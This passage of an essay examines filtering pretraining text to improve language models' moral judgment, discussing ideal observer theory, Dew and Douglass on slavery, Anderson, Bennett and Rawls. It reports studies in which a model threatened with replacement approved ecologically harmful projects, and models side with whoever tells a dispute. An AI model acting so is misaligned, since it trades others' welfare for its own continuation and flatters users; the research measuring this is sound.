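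A curator who wants verdict-independent criteria can't copy this step, because the constitution already contains moral commitments. The tests also have answers that hardly anyone disputes. Good reasons evidently helped the model keep to a verdict its developer had chosen, but people don't disagree about blackmail the way they do about kidney sales. A collection with good reasons on both sides of a disputed question might have a quite different effect.

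### Facts without moral instruction

Training on facts comes closer to giving a model the full information an ideal judge would have. In *Teach reality, not ethics*, Northen and Wang (2026) built a collection from research papers about how people and ecosystems depend on each other, on subjects such as pollination, fisheries and disease. A language model rewrote 934 cases as prose about decisions. The researchers also made a control collection with the same number of documents, which were similar in length, style and structure of reasoning but didn't involve living things.

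One experiment tested a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, on 40 scenarios in which one option protected the interests of people, nature and AI alike. The original model chose that option 22 times. It chose it 33 times after training on the ecological texts, and 17 times after training on the control texts, which were careful prose about unrelated subjects. The drop from 22 to 17 could easily be chance, but the gap between 33 and 17 is too large to dismiss, even with one model and one training run.

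Results from a larger model suggest that the training did something other than fill gaps in its knowledge. Qwen3.6-27B had to decide whether to finance development projects, some of which would do serious ecological harm that the proposals described but did not name. Without pressure, the original model declined 99 percent of the harmful projects, so it could already recognize the harm. When it was told it would be replaced unless it approved enough financing, it declined only 16 percent. The model trained on ecological texts declined 72 percent under the same threat. However, it was also overly cautious about sound projects, and it invented facts in about a quarter of the responses checked, compared with about a sixth for the original.

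This collection differs in two ways from one based on the idea of an ideal judge. The researchers screened papers for relevance and for "polarity", roughly the direction in which their findings point, so the selection depended partly on the papers' conclusions. The texts also included the claim that AI systems depend on nature to remain capable, because living things are a source of new materials and algorithms. This argument appeals to the AI's own interests, which an ideal judge would not have, though it may well make a model more protective of forests.

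### Contested political questions

In *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?*, Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues (2025) compared the political positions of three families of open models with those in their training data. They classified the positions in a sample of the training documents on eight issues that deeply divide people, including migration, welfare and the environment. They also had the models respond many times to 239 statements from European voting guides. The positions in the data and the models had an average correlation of 0.88. For one model, Pythia, the correlation was 0.66, which could be chance because the comparison covered only eight issues.

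The researchers say that this does not show causation. The four pretraining datasets also had an average correlation of 0.96 with one another, so a model's opinions would probably match another model's training data almost as well as its own. The match therefore can't show that the model got its opinions from the particular texts it was trained on.

The study also suggests that ordinary filtering changes the mix of opinions only a little. The developers of OLMo 3, one of the three families, trained it first on a broad web collection and then on a more heavily filtered one. Left-leaning documents outnumbered right-leaning ones by 1.77 to 1 in the broad collection and by 1.66 to 1 in the filtered one. A moral filter with stricter and different criteria might change the balance more, and a curator can measure the effect before training.

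### What later training leaves in place

A change in pretraining matters to users only if it persists after post-training, and in the experiment by Tice and colleagues it largely did. All the models went through the same post-training, which included safety examples. When then prompted to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model trained on text about good AI conduct chose misaligned actions 9 percent of the time, compared with 34 percent for the model trained on ordinary web text. Adding the good examples only in the last 1 percent of base training kept much of the benefit. The rate of misaligned actions after post-training was 15.2 percent, compared with 13.2 percent when the researchers added the examples throughout.

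Kutasov and colleagues likewise found that the effects of training on documents about Claude's constitution lasted through reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and a scoring system rewards its better attempts. This may be partly because the scoring system often starts as a pretrained model too. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (2026) reports that these systems keep value biases from their own pretraining, although enough human preference data can narrow the differences between them.

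A curator could select excellent moral texts and still lose much of the benefit to later training on data unrelated to ethics. *Helpfulness Hurts* (2026) tested the effects of further training on a model that had already learned from texts about compassion for animals. General examples of helpful answers lowered its score on an English test of moral reasoning by 25.5 percentage points and left it below the base model on 10 of 16 dimensions. Programming examples instead left it above the base model on 12 of the 16.

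### Keeping poor texts and labelling them

Dropping poor texts also removes information about what poor reasoning looks like. Using models that were tiny by current standards, *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences* (Korbak et al., 2023) compared five ways of using automatic scores during pretraining to reduce problems such as offensive language and leaked personal details. The best method overall was conditional training, which keeps the poor texts and labels each passage with a "good" or "bad" tag in front of it. It cut unwanted output by up to a factor of ten and preserved more of the model's general ability than filtering did.

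A model learns to represent a feature of text when that feature helps it predict the next word. If every text about kidney sales were calm and well informed, representing those qualities separately from the subject would not help the model predict words. A developer who later asked for a more careful answer would be relying on a distinction the model had barely learned. When the collection also contains careless texts, carelessness predicts certain words and arguments, so the model learns to represent the difference between careful and careless writing.

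For *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models* (2025), Kenneth Li and colleagues trained models with a billion parameters on mixtures of clean and toxic text. More toxic text made the base models more toxic, but it also gave them an internal representation of toxicity that was clearer and more separate from other features. When the researchers then adjusted the models' internal activity to move it away from toxicity, the models trained on toxic text reached a better balance between clean output and general ability.

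One result from Tice and colleagues fits this account. The model trained on extra stories about bad AI conduct made more misaligned choices than the ordinary model at first, but fewer after both went through the same post-training. They trained only one model of each kind, so this may be a coincidence.

Toxic language is much easier to recognize than partiality, so labels for moral texts would probably be less accurate than toxicity labels. Because careful texts are rare, even a grader that seldom errs could give most of its "careful" tags to careless texts, and the model would learn that the tag means very little. Separate tags for knowledge, impartiality and reflection would at least let a developer see which tags a model had learned to follow.

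### Models trained only on old books

Several groups have gone much further than filtering and trained models on historical text instead of the modern web. Radford, Levine and Duvenaud released Talkie in 2026, a model with 13 billion parameters trained on 260 billion tokens of English text published before 1931. In *A Language Model from 1913*, Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026) built a model with 7.2 billion parameters from texts published between 1700 and 1913. They also describe Mr. Chatterbox, a much smaller model trained on British texts from 1837 to 1899.

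These models are relevant because printed books have already passed a kind of source filter. Each book had an author able to write at length, a publisher that accepted it and a library that kept it. Almost 98 percent of the text Luo and colleagues used came from digitized library books, mainly Harvard's. If education and composure were enough to bring moral judgment close to the ideal, a model trained on these books should judge well even on subjects that people of its period judged badly.

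The most direct evidence against that hope comes from *Wieszcz-XIX* (2026), which describes models trained from scratch on Polish text from before 1918. The researchers prompted two of them with a period phrase about "the Jewish question" in Galicia. The smaller model produced a stock character of antisemitic writing, a Jewish tavern-keeper who spreads drunkenness. The larger one imitated a demographic study and made up its statistics, setting 700,000 foreign Jews against 82,000 in the whole province. A filter based on tone or the presence of statistics would rate the fake demography above the crude stereotype, though both express the same prejudice.

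This is only one prompt, and it named the topic. A neutral opening about news from Warsaw led to a birth notice instead. Both models were very small, with 107 million and 349 million parameters, so their size may explain some of the nonsense. The example still shows that a model can learn a period's shared error along with its most respectable style.

Few studies have tested these models' moral views. *Time Machine Experiments* (Yakura, Schimmelpfennig et al., 2026) collected moral judgments from Talkie and from GPT-5.5, a modern model, on 12 questions adapted from old opinion surveys. One is about a married woman who takes a paid job although her husband can support her. The purpose was to study people, so 240 participants each tried to predict the answers of one of the two models. They also rated, on a seven-point scale, how much people a century ago valued kindness and honesty. The rating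 fell from 5.49 to 4.66 among those who predicted Talkie's answers, but only from 5.54 to 5.39 among those who predicted GPT-5.5's.

Talkie's answers evidently struck modern readers as less admirable than they had expected, but the experiment did not score the answers for impartiality or accuracy. Yakura and colleagues also warn that such a model does not establish what people of its period believed. *Chronologic* (2026), a test of how well models represent the past, makes the related point that written records are a biased sample of past behaviour. When asked to take on a character, Talkie favours physicians, journalists and gentlemen, according to *Are "Vintage LLMs" the start of a new humanistic field?*

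Modern influences make the moral views of these models even harder to interpret. Luo and colleagues note that Talkie can name the American president of 1936. Its makers used examples from etiquette manuals, encyclopedias and letter-writing guides to teach it to converse, then used a language model to judge its answers, which can introduce modern habits. A polite answer about servants or wives might therefore reflect the 1920s, an etiquette manual or the preferences of a recent chatbot. The base version, without the conversational training, would be better for moral tests.

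An earlier project, *ProgressGym* (2024), aimed to track moral change across nine centuries using 18 historical models. It adapted existing modern models to each century's texts instead of training new ones from scratch. This made the models more capable, but nobody can be sure which century a particular judgment comes from.

### Sounding impartial and being impartial

A filtered model may write in the measured tone of the essays it learned from and still favour whoever is asking. De Kuthy Meurers, Parisi and Bohnet (2026), in *Consistency Is Not Validity*, found a gap of this kind at Google DeepMind. They took 156 moral dilemmas from four classic novels and had a small model argue each one from the standpoint of five ethical theories. The model also compared its own arguments in pairs, and training rewarded the ones it preferred. By one standard its judging was reasonable, since it agreed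 with human readers in 93 percent of the cases where they strongly preferred one argument and it gave a clear preference.

After training, the model sounded more decisive and used words such as "must" and "should" more often. It also became more consistent, and reversing the order of the options in ambiguous dilemmas changed its verdict 6.6 percent of the time, down from 14.3 percent. But when people described a personal conflict, the model still sided with whichever party told the story in 44.0 percent of cases, down only from 45.3 percent. It accepted the user's framing of a problem slightly more often, and its accuracy in identifying the morals of fables fell from 56.5 to 53.4 percent.

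The experiment used rewards, not selected texts, so a source filter might work better. But the experiment's results still show that a curator can't take steadier verdicts as proof of impartiality. A model that tells both people in a quarrel that they are right favors whoever is speaking, however well it argues. *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (2026) reports the same weakness in four other models. Retelling a story from a different perspective reversed their verdicts in at least 21 percent of cases.

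*Justice After Identity* (Neuman, 2026) proposes several tests that examine more than an answer's wording. One assigns the model different identities, such as rich or poor, employer or worker, and checks whether its judgment follows the interests of the assigned identity. Another places the model behind a veil of ignorance, with either an equal chance of being each person or a chance that depends on the size of each group. A third uses invented peoples called Orins, Belans and Taves, so that the model cannot rely on familiar opinions about real groups. Researchers can also reverse the usual roles by making a historically dominant group the poorest, to see whether the model responds to actual disadvantage or to a familiar label.

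A researcher could ask a model to rate kidney sales from 0 (forbid) to 10 (allow) and change only who is asking. If the model gives a patient 8, a seller in debt 4 and a broker 9, its ratings vary by 5 points, while an impartial judge's should stay the same. But a model that answers 5 to everything would get a perfect score, so the researcher also needs a test that changes a fact both sides of the debate consider relevant, such as the rate of serious complications among donors. An informed judge's rating should change if that rate rises from 1 percent to 20 percent.

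### The missing experiment

A direct test would need at least seven copies, or arms, of one partly trained model, each trained on a different selection of moral text. Everything else would stay the same, including the non-moral text, the number of moral tokens and the later post-training.

| Arm | Moral texts used in training |
|---|---|
| Unfiltered | A random sample |
| Source filter | Only texts that pass a rubric for knowledge, impartiality and reflection |
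| Balanced source filter | Passing texts, with the same split of verdicts as the random sample |
| Upsampling | All texts, with the passing ones repeated |
| Labelling | All texts, with tags for each quality |
| Tone filter | Calm texts, whatever their other qualities |
| Verdict filter | Texts that reach the curator's conclusions, however they argue |

The balanced source filter separates the effect of argument quality from the effect of how many texts take each side, which an ordinary source filter would mix. Suppose 50 percent of the random sample supports kidney sales, but only 40 percent of the texts that pass the filter do. A model trained on the filtered texts might oppose kidney sales simply because it has read more opposition. The balanced filter restores the 50 percent share, so only the quality of the arguments can explain any remaining difference from the unfiltered arm. The tone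 filter would show how much of the benefit comes from style.

The outcome measures should not require the researchers to know the right answer to a disputed question:

- How much does a verdict change when the researchers swap the speaker's role or exchange the identities of the parties?
- How often does the model side with both parties to the same quarrel?
- How much does a verdict change when the prompt supplies the relevant facts? A model that has already absorbed those facts should change less.
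- Does the verdict respond when an agreed and relevant fact changes?
- Can the model still describe accurately what angry, partisan or misinformed people believe?
- How much general ability does the model lose, and which differences remain after post-training?

Researchers should take these measurements before post-training as well as after. Base models often follow instructions badly, but *Unsupervised Elicitation of Moral Values from Language Models* (Alizadeh, Gilardi and Samei, 2026) describes a method that draws moral judgments from them without human labels, by searching for a set of answers that fit together.

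The experiment would take a lot of compute, but not a prohibitive amount. A full training run took Tice and colleagues about 20,000 GPU-hours on H100 chips. Seven arms with three runs each, to allow for chance, would take about 420,000. If all the runs shared the first 500 billion of their 550 billion training tokens, the total would fall to roughly 56,000 GPU-hours, with about 18,000 for the shared part and 38,000 for the 21 separate endings.

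Good text may be harder to find than computing time. If only about 22,000 moral texts on the web have all three qualities, as estimated earlier, the filter yields about 15 million tokens, at roughly 670 tokens per text. If 2.5 percent of moral texts qualify, which is the more hopeful estimate, it yields about 370 million. The larger amount is close to the 500 million tokens that Tice and colleagues added late in training. The smaller amount would require heavy repetition, and the unfiltered arm would have to repeat a random set of texts just as often to keep the comparison fair. But Anthropic's 3 million tokens of advice had a large effect in fine-tuning, so even a small collection might be enough at that stage.

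The source filter would pass this test if it beat both the unfiltered arm and the tone filter on role swaps and two-sided quarrels, without making the model less responsive to relevant facts. If the tone filter did equally well, grading sources for knowledge and impartiality would have added no measurable benefit. If the ordinary source filter changed the model's verdicts but the balanced version did not, the change would probably have come from the mix of conclusions.

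None of these measures can detect an error that all the careful authors share. A historical version of the experiment might, because later generations have reached a firm verdict on some questions. Researchers could train models on texts from before 1860, with and without the filter, and ask them about slavery. The grader would have to be a model trained only on texts from the period, since a present-day model might give abolitionist essays higher scores simply because their conclusion is now accepted.

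## Whose moral testimony does the filter remove?

A source filter's criteria would conflict if it were run on old texts about slavery. The people who know most about a wrong are often those who suffered it, but they have a stake in what happens next, and many are angry when they write. The experience that makes them informed therefore counts against them on impartiality and calm. The author in the kidney example whose brother fell ill was in the same position.

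Because an ideal judge is imaginary, it can know exactly what an injury is like without having suffered it, so its knowledge doesn't conflict with its impartiality. Real authors mostly learn what an injury is like by suffering it themselves or living with someone who did. A curator who looks for texts that are each informed, impartial and reflective is therefore likely to exclude a larger share of first-hand witnesses than of other authors.

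### Dew and Douglass

In August 1831 Nat Turner, an enslaved preacher, led a revolt in Virginia in which the rebels killed more than 50 white people. That winter the state legislature debated whether to end slavery gradually, and voted against acting. Thomas Roderick Dew, a professor at the College of William and Mary, then published his *Review of the Debate in the Virginia Legislature of 1831 and 1832* (1832), which became one of the best-known scholarly defences of slavery.

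Dew draws on ancient history, scripture, political economy and the census. The emancipation plans he attacks would have shipped the freed people abroad, and his main argument is that Virginia could not afford to pay for the ships and compensate the owners. He values the state's 470,000 enslaved people at an average of $200 each, or $94 million in all, nearly a third of its wealth. He also answers his opponents one by one, including Thomas Jefferson, who had written that owners' children learn tyranny from slavery. He asserts that no one on earth is merrier than the American slave. He concedes that slavery goes against the spirit of Christianity, but denies that anyone must therefore abolish it where it already exists.

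The *Narrative of the Life of Frederick Douglass, an American Slave* (1845) is about one life. Douglass had escaped from Maryland seven years earlier and was still legally another man's property. He describes being separated from his mother as a baby, watching his owner whip his aunt, and spending a year under a farmer known for breaking young slaves. He names owners, overseers and places, which let readers check his story but also made him easier to recapture. The book ends with a furious appendix that attacks the slaveholders' religion as a fraud and includes a parody of one of their hymns.

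Dew scores higher than Douglass on all the easiest proxies. He cites statistics and authorities, writes like a professor, and gives his opponents many pages. His father was a slaveholding planter, but a grader would have to look that up. Douglass announces his stake on the title page and cites few authorities. A classifier that reads only the first few hundred words wouldn't reach Douglass's own words, because his book opens with a preface by the white abolitionist William Lloyd Garrison, who vouches for him.

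Douglass fares better under the six-point rubric proposed earlier, because the grader must ignore tone, citations and titles. In the table, "records" means the grader checks facts against statistics, laws and published histories. "Testimony" means the grader also counts what people who had lived in slavery said it was like.

| Criterion | Dew, records | Douglass, records | Dew, testimony | Douglass, testimony |
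|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate facts | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| A fact against its own side | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Effects on each group | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| One standard for everyone | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| States an opposing argument | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Answers it | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Total | 5 | 5 | 3 | 6 |

If the filter checks accuracy against records alone, Dew and Douglass tie and both pass. Dew loses a point because he insists on compensation for owners who would lose their property but never asks what those owners owe the people whose labour they took. Douglass loses the point for accuracy because no census recorded the whippings he describes.

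Otherwise Douglass does well for an angry author. He reports that slaves in Baltimore lived far better than slaves on plantations, and he praises one of the men he worked for, which a propagandist would have left out. He also shows what slavery did to owners. Sophia Auld was kind and began teaching him to read, but she turned harsh once she got used to having a slave. He judges slaveholders by the Christianity they professed, and he answers a standard biblical defence of slavery, that God had cursed the descendants of Noah's son Ham, by pointing out that a growing number of slaves had white fathers.

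Once testimony counts as information, Dew drops to three points and fails. His arithmetic still holds, but his case also depends on the claim that enslaved people were content. Douglass explains how a learned man could believe this. He writes that people took the slaves' singing as a sign of happiness, but slaves sang most when they were most unhappy. He also tells of a slave who met his owner, Colonel Lloyd, on the road, did not recognize him, and admitted that his master treated him badly. A few weeks later Lloyd's overseer told the man he had been sold to a Georgia trader for finding fault with his master. Slaves therefore nearly always told strangers who questioned them that they were contented. Interviewing many of them could have made Dew more confident without making him better informed.

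Other graders might score some of these points differently, and anyone who knows how the debate ended may be too generous to Douglass. He also made mistakes. His book accuses his grandmother's owners of leaving her to die alone in a hut, but in 1849 he acknowledged that a former owner had taken her in. Dew's argument depends on the claim that slaves were contented, while Douglass's doesn't rely on the story about his grandmother.

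What enslavement was like is a non-moral fact, so Firth's definition allows the ideal judge to know it. In practice, though, a grader needs Douglass's testimony to score Dew correctly, and won't have it if the filter has already removed authors with a stake. Scholarly sources would not have made up for the loss. According to *Slavery's absence from histories of moral and political philosophy* (2024), university courses in moral philosophy regularly discussed slavery from the sixteenth century until abolition, and the dominant textbooks were deeply conservative on it even by the standards of their time.

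### What existing filters remove

Nobody seems to have measured how often current filters delete testimony from people who were wronged. Two studies of filters built for other purposes give some idea of the risk.

OpenAI selected web pages for GPT-3, its 2020 language model, with a classifier trained to tell Wikipedia, books and popular web pages from random web text. In *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?*, Gururangan, Card and colleagues (2022) rebuilt this classifier and ran it on 910,000 articles from 1,410 American high school newspapers. Articles from larger schools in richer, better educated and more urban areas got higher scores.

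Each factor had a small effect. On a scale of 0 to 100 percent, a score one percentage point higher was associated with twice the local house prices, or with four times as many students. Together, the effects were larger. By the study's estimates, a school of 2,000 students in a fully urban county, where 70 percent of local adults have degrees and homes cost $800,000, would score about 15 points above a school of 250 students in a fully rural county, where 15 percent have degrees and homes cost $100,000. All the factors together explained only 14 percent of the variation between schools.

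Other results show that the filter's classifier penalized some marks of first-hand writing without rewarding accuracy. In a sample of 10,000 opinion pieces, those that used "I", "we" or "you" scored about five points lower, after adjustment for topic and length. In a set of English exam essays, answers about whether advertisements exaggerate scored far higher than answers about whether to travel in a group, a question that tends to draw out personal experience. Among Pulitzer Prize-winning books, the classifier favoured non-fiction and novels over poetry and plays. It gave news from unreliable outlets about the same scores as news from reliable ones.

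Developers have since moved to other filters, and this one was never designed to select for moral judgment. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (Ziems, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) still cites the study as an example of how developers' values can enter a model through their definition of quality.

Filters that remove harmful language raise a different problem. In *What Are They Filtering Out?*, Stranisci and Hardmeier (2026) applied seven filters to five samples of English web pages, each with about 103,000 documents and 128,000 mentions of identifiable people. They classified the people by gender and as Western or "post-colonial", a category that also includes minorities in Western countries, such as African Americans. The table gives the percentage of mentions that five of the filters removed.

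| Filter | Western men | Western women | Post-colonial men | Post-colonial women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| List of banned words (used for C4) | 2.3 | 4.2 | 1.6 | 3.0 |
| List of hate-speech terms | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.9 |
| Profanity classifier | 0.21 | 0.89 | 0.22 | 0.52 |
| Similarity to Wikipedia | 15.1 | 12.7 | 17.2 | 11.2 |
| Similarity to popular web pages | 44.6 | 33.1 | 42.6 | 33.4 |

The first three filters target harmful language, and each removed women at the highest rate. The profanity classifier removed mentions of Western women about four times as often as mentions of Western men, but this was only about 200 mentions of women per sample. Much of the gap may come from pornography, since "pornographic actor" was the most common occupation among the Western women whom the harm filters removed. The last two filters, which select for quality, removed more men. They also kept most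 of the sentences that the harm filters had flagged, and the Wikipedia filter kept about nine in ten.

These figures count the people a text mentions, most of them well known enough for an entry in Wikidata, a public database. They don't count authors, so they can't show whose testimony was removed. The word lists are better evidence of that. "Slave" was among the five most frequent matches for the list of hate-speech terms, and in this test a single match was enough to remove a sentence. Such a filter would delete the title of Douglass's book and much of its text. It would also delete much of Dew's essay, so the model would learn little about slavery from either side.

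### Anderson on reflection and power

Elizabeth Anderson, a philosopher at the University of Michigan, argues from the history of abolition that advantaged authors usually can't correct their own bias by thinking harder. If they could, losing Douglass would do less damage, because a good enough filter could rely on the most reflective members of Dew's class.

Anderson argues that people who hold power over others without having to answer to them find it hard to tell what is right from what they want. When a moral principle threatens their interests, they bend the facts or reinterpret the principle, often without noticing. Further reflection gives them better rationalizations. They need other people to reject their terms in a way they cannot ignore, which Anderson calls contention. Contention includes argument, but also petitions, boycotts, strikes and escape.

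Britain is one of Anderson's main examples. John Newton, who later wrote the hymn "Amazing Grace", was a slave-ship captain and a deeply religious man. University of Bath's *Movements must be built from the bottom up*, a summary of one of Anderson's lectures, recounts that he felt no scruples about the trade at the time and came to view it with horror only after abolitionists had begun to challenge it seriously. In *Interview by Simon Cushing* (Anderson, 2014), she credits the British abolitionists with inventing the social movement, with its local committees, petitions, slogans and publicity campaigns. She describes such movements as a way to correct the moral biases of the powerful.

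Nicolas de Condorcet, the French philosopher, is a harder case for a source filter because he opposed slavery. He accepted that it violated universal rights, yet he wanted to phase it out over decades. In *Why Moral Reasoning is Insufficient for Moral Progress*, Tam reports Anderson's view that Condorcet wanted this delay because he imagined that people freed at once would form mobs and take revenge, while their former masters, whose crimes he had described himself, could teach them to use freedom responsibly. In *Learning From History with Elizabeth Anderson*, a 2018 podcast episode from the Prindle Institute for Ethics, Anderson points out that his gradualism was inconsistent with his writing on women, in which he demanded equal rights immediately.

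Condorcet's essay on slavery would probably pass any rubric for careful reasoning. The rubric's test of whether an author applies a common standard could reveal his bias only if the grader compared what he wrote about slaves with what he wrote about women. A filter that scores one document at a time never makes that comparison.

Authors who rightly condemn a practice may still misunderstand why it is wrong. In Tam's account of Anderson, many white abolitionists saw slavery mainly as cruelty and deprivation, and concluded that Black people needed pity and protection. Black abolitionists replied that Black people were owed freedom, dignity and full political rights. Anderson (2014) argues in *The Quest for Free Labor* that wherever freed people helped settle the terms of work after emancipation, they won more freedom than the abstract arguments of many white abolitionists would have given them.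 A model trained only on the writings of the most careful white abolitionists might condemn slavery and still recommend guardianship for the people it had harmed.

Tam doubts that the British case supports all of this. Enslaved people in the colonies did not take part equally or directly in the campaign in Britain, where most of the founders, petitioners and boycotters were white. By Anderson's own standard, advantaged people were speaking for others. Tam also thinks that many Britons already knew that slavery was wrong and went along with it because of shared social norms, until campaigners persuaded them that the trade disgraced the nation. On that reading, changing what Britons expected of one another mattered more than correcting their moral beliefs.

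There are other reasons to be less confident in the argument. It rests on a few historical cases, and nobody can test what would have happened in them without the protests. Animals cannot protest, yet many countries have laws against cruelty to them, so human reflection must sometimes help groups that cannot contest their treatment. Individuals also change their moral views. William Henry Brisbane, a planter and minister in South Carolina, published defences of slavery, came to doubt them after reading a moral philosophy textbook, and eventually freed the people he had owned.

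These objections do not defeat the weaker claim that a curator needs, which is that where one group has power over another, the reflections of the powerful are likely to share an error in their own favour, and choosing the most thoughtful among them will not remove it. Anderson claims only that beliefs are more reliable if they have survived contention. She compares contention to a blinded medical trial, which makes a result more trustworthy without guaranteeing that it is true. She also warns that a social movement is not progressive merely because it is a movement.

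Much contention consists of actions, which raises a further problem for a filter. Anderson answers slaveholders' claim that slaves were better off than Northern workers by pointing out that slaves kept escaping to the North, while no stream of free workers went south asking to be enslaved. A language model can learn this only from texts that record it, such as the newspaper notices in which owners offered rewards for runaways. Those notices contain no moral reasoning, so a moral filter would ignore them or score them very low, even though each one is an owner's admission that someone had rejected enslavement.

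### Bennett on sympathy and principle

*The Conscience of Huckleberry Finn* (Bennett, 1974) discusses a case in which reflection leads someone towards a wrong that sympathy prevents. In Mark Twain's novel, Huck, a white boy, is travelling down the Mississippi with Jim, who is escaping from slavery. Huck has never questioned the morality of rural Missouri, where a slave is property like any other. As they near the place where Jim will be free, Huck starts to think he is helping to rob Miss Watson, Jim's owner, who has never harmed him. He sets off in the canoe to report Jim. Then Jim calls him the best friend he ever had, and when two men hunting runaways ask who is on the raft, Huck says the man is white. He believes he has done wrong out of weakness.

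Bennett observes that all the reasons support Huck's conscience, which tells him to hand Jim over. Huck considers the interests of the person he thinks he is injuring, and he raises an excuse for himself and rejects it. He has no argument for protecting Jim, only a feeling: "I just felt sick." If he had written an essay that night, he could have argued far better for betraying Jim than for protecting him. A grader who scored his thoughts for reflection would prefer the ones that favor betrayal.

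Bennett also discusses two real people. Heinrich Himmler, who ran the Nazi concentration camps, told his generals that they had killed great numbers of people and remained decent. Bennett takes this to mean that Himmler still felt sympathy but let a sincere, monstrous morality override it. The eighteenth-century theologian Jonathan Edwards seems to have felt little sympathy. He argued that a punishment should match the crime, that any crime against an infinitely excellent God is infinitely bad, and that eternal torment is therefore just. The argument is orderly and consistent, but Bennett considers Edwards's morality worse than Himmler's.

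Bennett treats sympathy as fallible. His example is a mother who keeps the doctor away because she cannot bear her sick child's terror. Sympathy also favours people who are nearby, and Huck might have felt nothing for a runaway he had never met. Huck is fictional, and Twain wrote for readers who already knew that slavery was wrong, so the case illustrates a possibility without showing how common it is.

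Philosophers still argue about whether Huck deserves credit. *Huck Finn, Moral Reasons and Sympathy* (2012) defends him against James Montmarquet, who holds that an act is not praiseworthy if the person doesn't believe it is right. For a curator, it matters more whether a reaction like Huck's can be evidence that a principle is wrong. If it can, letters, diaries and novels that record such reactions belong in the collection even when they give no reasons, but a rubric that scores reasoning will reject most of them.

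### Replies from ideal observer theory

A defender of Firth can reply that Dew was never close to the ideal, because omnipercipience requires the judge to vividly picture what each person goes through, and Dew pictured slaves as merry. On this reply, the conditions conflict only in limited human beings, and the mistake is to treat statistics as full information.

The filter would then need another criterion for knowledge. A text's claims about how a group experiences a practice should draw on accounts that members of the group were free to give. Dew fails this test because the people he described could not safely contradict him. The criterion does not depend on a text's moral verdict, since it would also count against opponents of slavery who wanted to free people and ship them abroad without asking what they wanted. Its limit is that reading about an experience is not the same as having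 it. Douglass wrote that to understand his first days as a fugitive in New York, a person must either live through them or imagine being in the same situation, but text can only help a reader imagine them.

Kawall also answers critics who find the ideal observer too remote. Margaret Urban Walker complains that moral philosophers picture a detached judge and overlook close friends, parents and counsellors, who have learned what it is like to be a particular person. Marilyn Friedman argues that people rarely see their own prejudices and need dialogue with others to find them. Kawall accepts both points but replies that an ideal observer theorist can adopt these methods, because the theory defines what makes an act right without restricting how people find out which acts are right.

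A curator could adopt them in two ways. One is to give higher scores to authors who have known the affected people well, such as a nurse who looks after kidney donors. The other is to keep exchanges whole, with each essay next to the best replies to it, so that the model can learn which claims survived. But knowing people well informs an author only if those people can speak freely. Slaveholders lived among their slaves for decades, and Colonel Lloyd's treatment of the man on the road shows why many learned so little from it.

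Stark makes the point that would change the filter most, which is that Firth never tells people to deliberate like the ideal observer. Kawall adds that an impartial observer could approve of someone favouring the people they love. The standard must therefore be impartial, but the people whose views help to meet it need not be. Similarly, in court both parties give partisan testimony, and only the judge has to be neutral.

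For training data, this suggests judging the impartiality of the whole corpus instead of each text. Suppose a curator has 100 accurate texts about kidney sales. Doctors, lawyers and academics with no stake wrote 70 of them, patients waiting for a kidney wrote 20, and people who had sold one wrote 10. A filter that rejects every author with a stake keeps the 70 and removes every text by someone who has needed or sold a kidney. A corpus-level rule keeps all 100 and then checks the balance between the groups. Including each seller's text twice would give sellers and patients equal shares of the corpus, about 18 percent each.

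Balancing the corpus cannot mean giving every interested party equal space, because slaveholders would then get as much space as the people they enslaved. The curator has to ask what each author was in a position to know. A slaveholder is a good source on his own debts but a poor one on whether the people he enslaves are content. Labels could help by distinguishing testimony about an experience from arguments about what to do.

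The court analogy is also incomplete, because a corpus has no judge. A model that learns to predict partisan texts from every side may become good at arguing for whichever side is asking. Later training would have to teach it to weigh the testimony, and swapping the parties' roles in a dispute would show whether it had learned to.

A corpus-level rule also needs a list of the groups that a practice affects. People can agree on this list fairly easily for kidney sales, but the two sides in a debate about abortion or eating meat disagree about who belongs on it.

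## Do the curators' own verdicts enter through the filter?

A curator who lists the groups that a practice affects has made a moral judgment before scoring a single text. A critic of the source filter can argue that such judgments run all the way through it, so that the curator's opinions decide which texts pass, although the published criteria mention only knowledge, impartiality and reflection. This smuggling argument has four premises:

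1. To build a source filter, curators must choose the idealizing conditions, interpret them and apply them to texts.
2. The facts alone do not settle these decisions, so curators rely on their own sense of what good moral reasoning looks like.
3. That sense depends partly on which moral conclusions they already accept.
4. If it does, texts that share the curators' conclusions will pass more often than equally good texts that do not.

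The source filter is therefore, at least in part, a verdict filter.

Most of the dispute is about premise 3. Curators choose the conditions and then apply them, and the premise could be true of one step and false of the other, so the evidence for each step has to be considered separately.

### Choosing the conditions

Firth's restriction to non-ethical facts is a defence against premise 3. Supporters and opponents of a kidney market can agree that a judge should know the complication rate among donors, because neither side concedes a moral conclusion by agreeing.

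John Rawls imposed a similar restriction on real people in *Outline of a Decision Procedure for Ethics* (1951). He hoped to find moral principles by working out which ones would reproduce the considered judgments of competent people. A competent judge has at least normal intelligence, knows the facts of the case, looks for reasons on both sides, is willing to reconsider, tries to allow for personal prejudices, and can imagine what the conflicting interests mean to the people who have them. The list leaves out the judge's conclusions and principles. Rawls wanted to count a principle as reasonable partly because competent judges apply it, which would be circular if applying it were what made them competent.

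Rawls also had a positive reason for the list. In every kind of inquiry, people who know more and stay open to evidence are more likely to find things out. Ideologies, by contrast, restrict moral insight to members of a particular race, class or institution, and such membership has no known connection with finding things out. A curator can use this contrast to test a proposed criterion by asking whether authors on both sides could meet it without changing their minds. For example, a defender of kidney sales could report the complication rate and still hold that view, but would have to abandon it to "recognize that the body is not a commodity".

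One of Rawls's further requirements does refer to verdicts. A judgment counts only if competent judges mostly agree on similar cases. If a third of them decide one way, a third the other way and the rest cannot decide, Rawls discards all their judgments on that point. The rule treats both sides alike, but applying it requires reading the verdicts first. A filter that copied the rule would delete everything on kidney sales if careful authors were evenly split.

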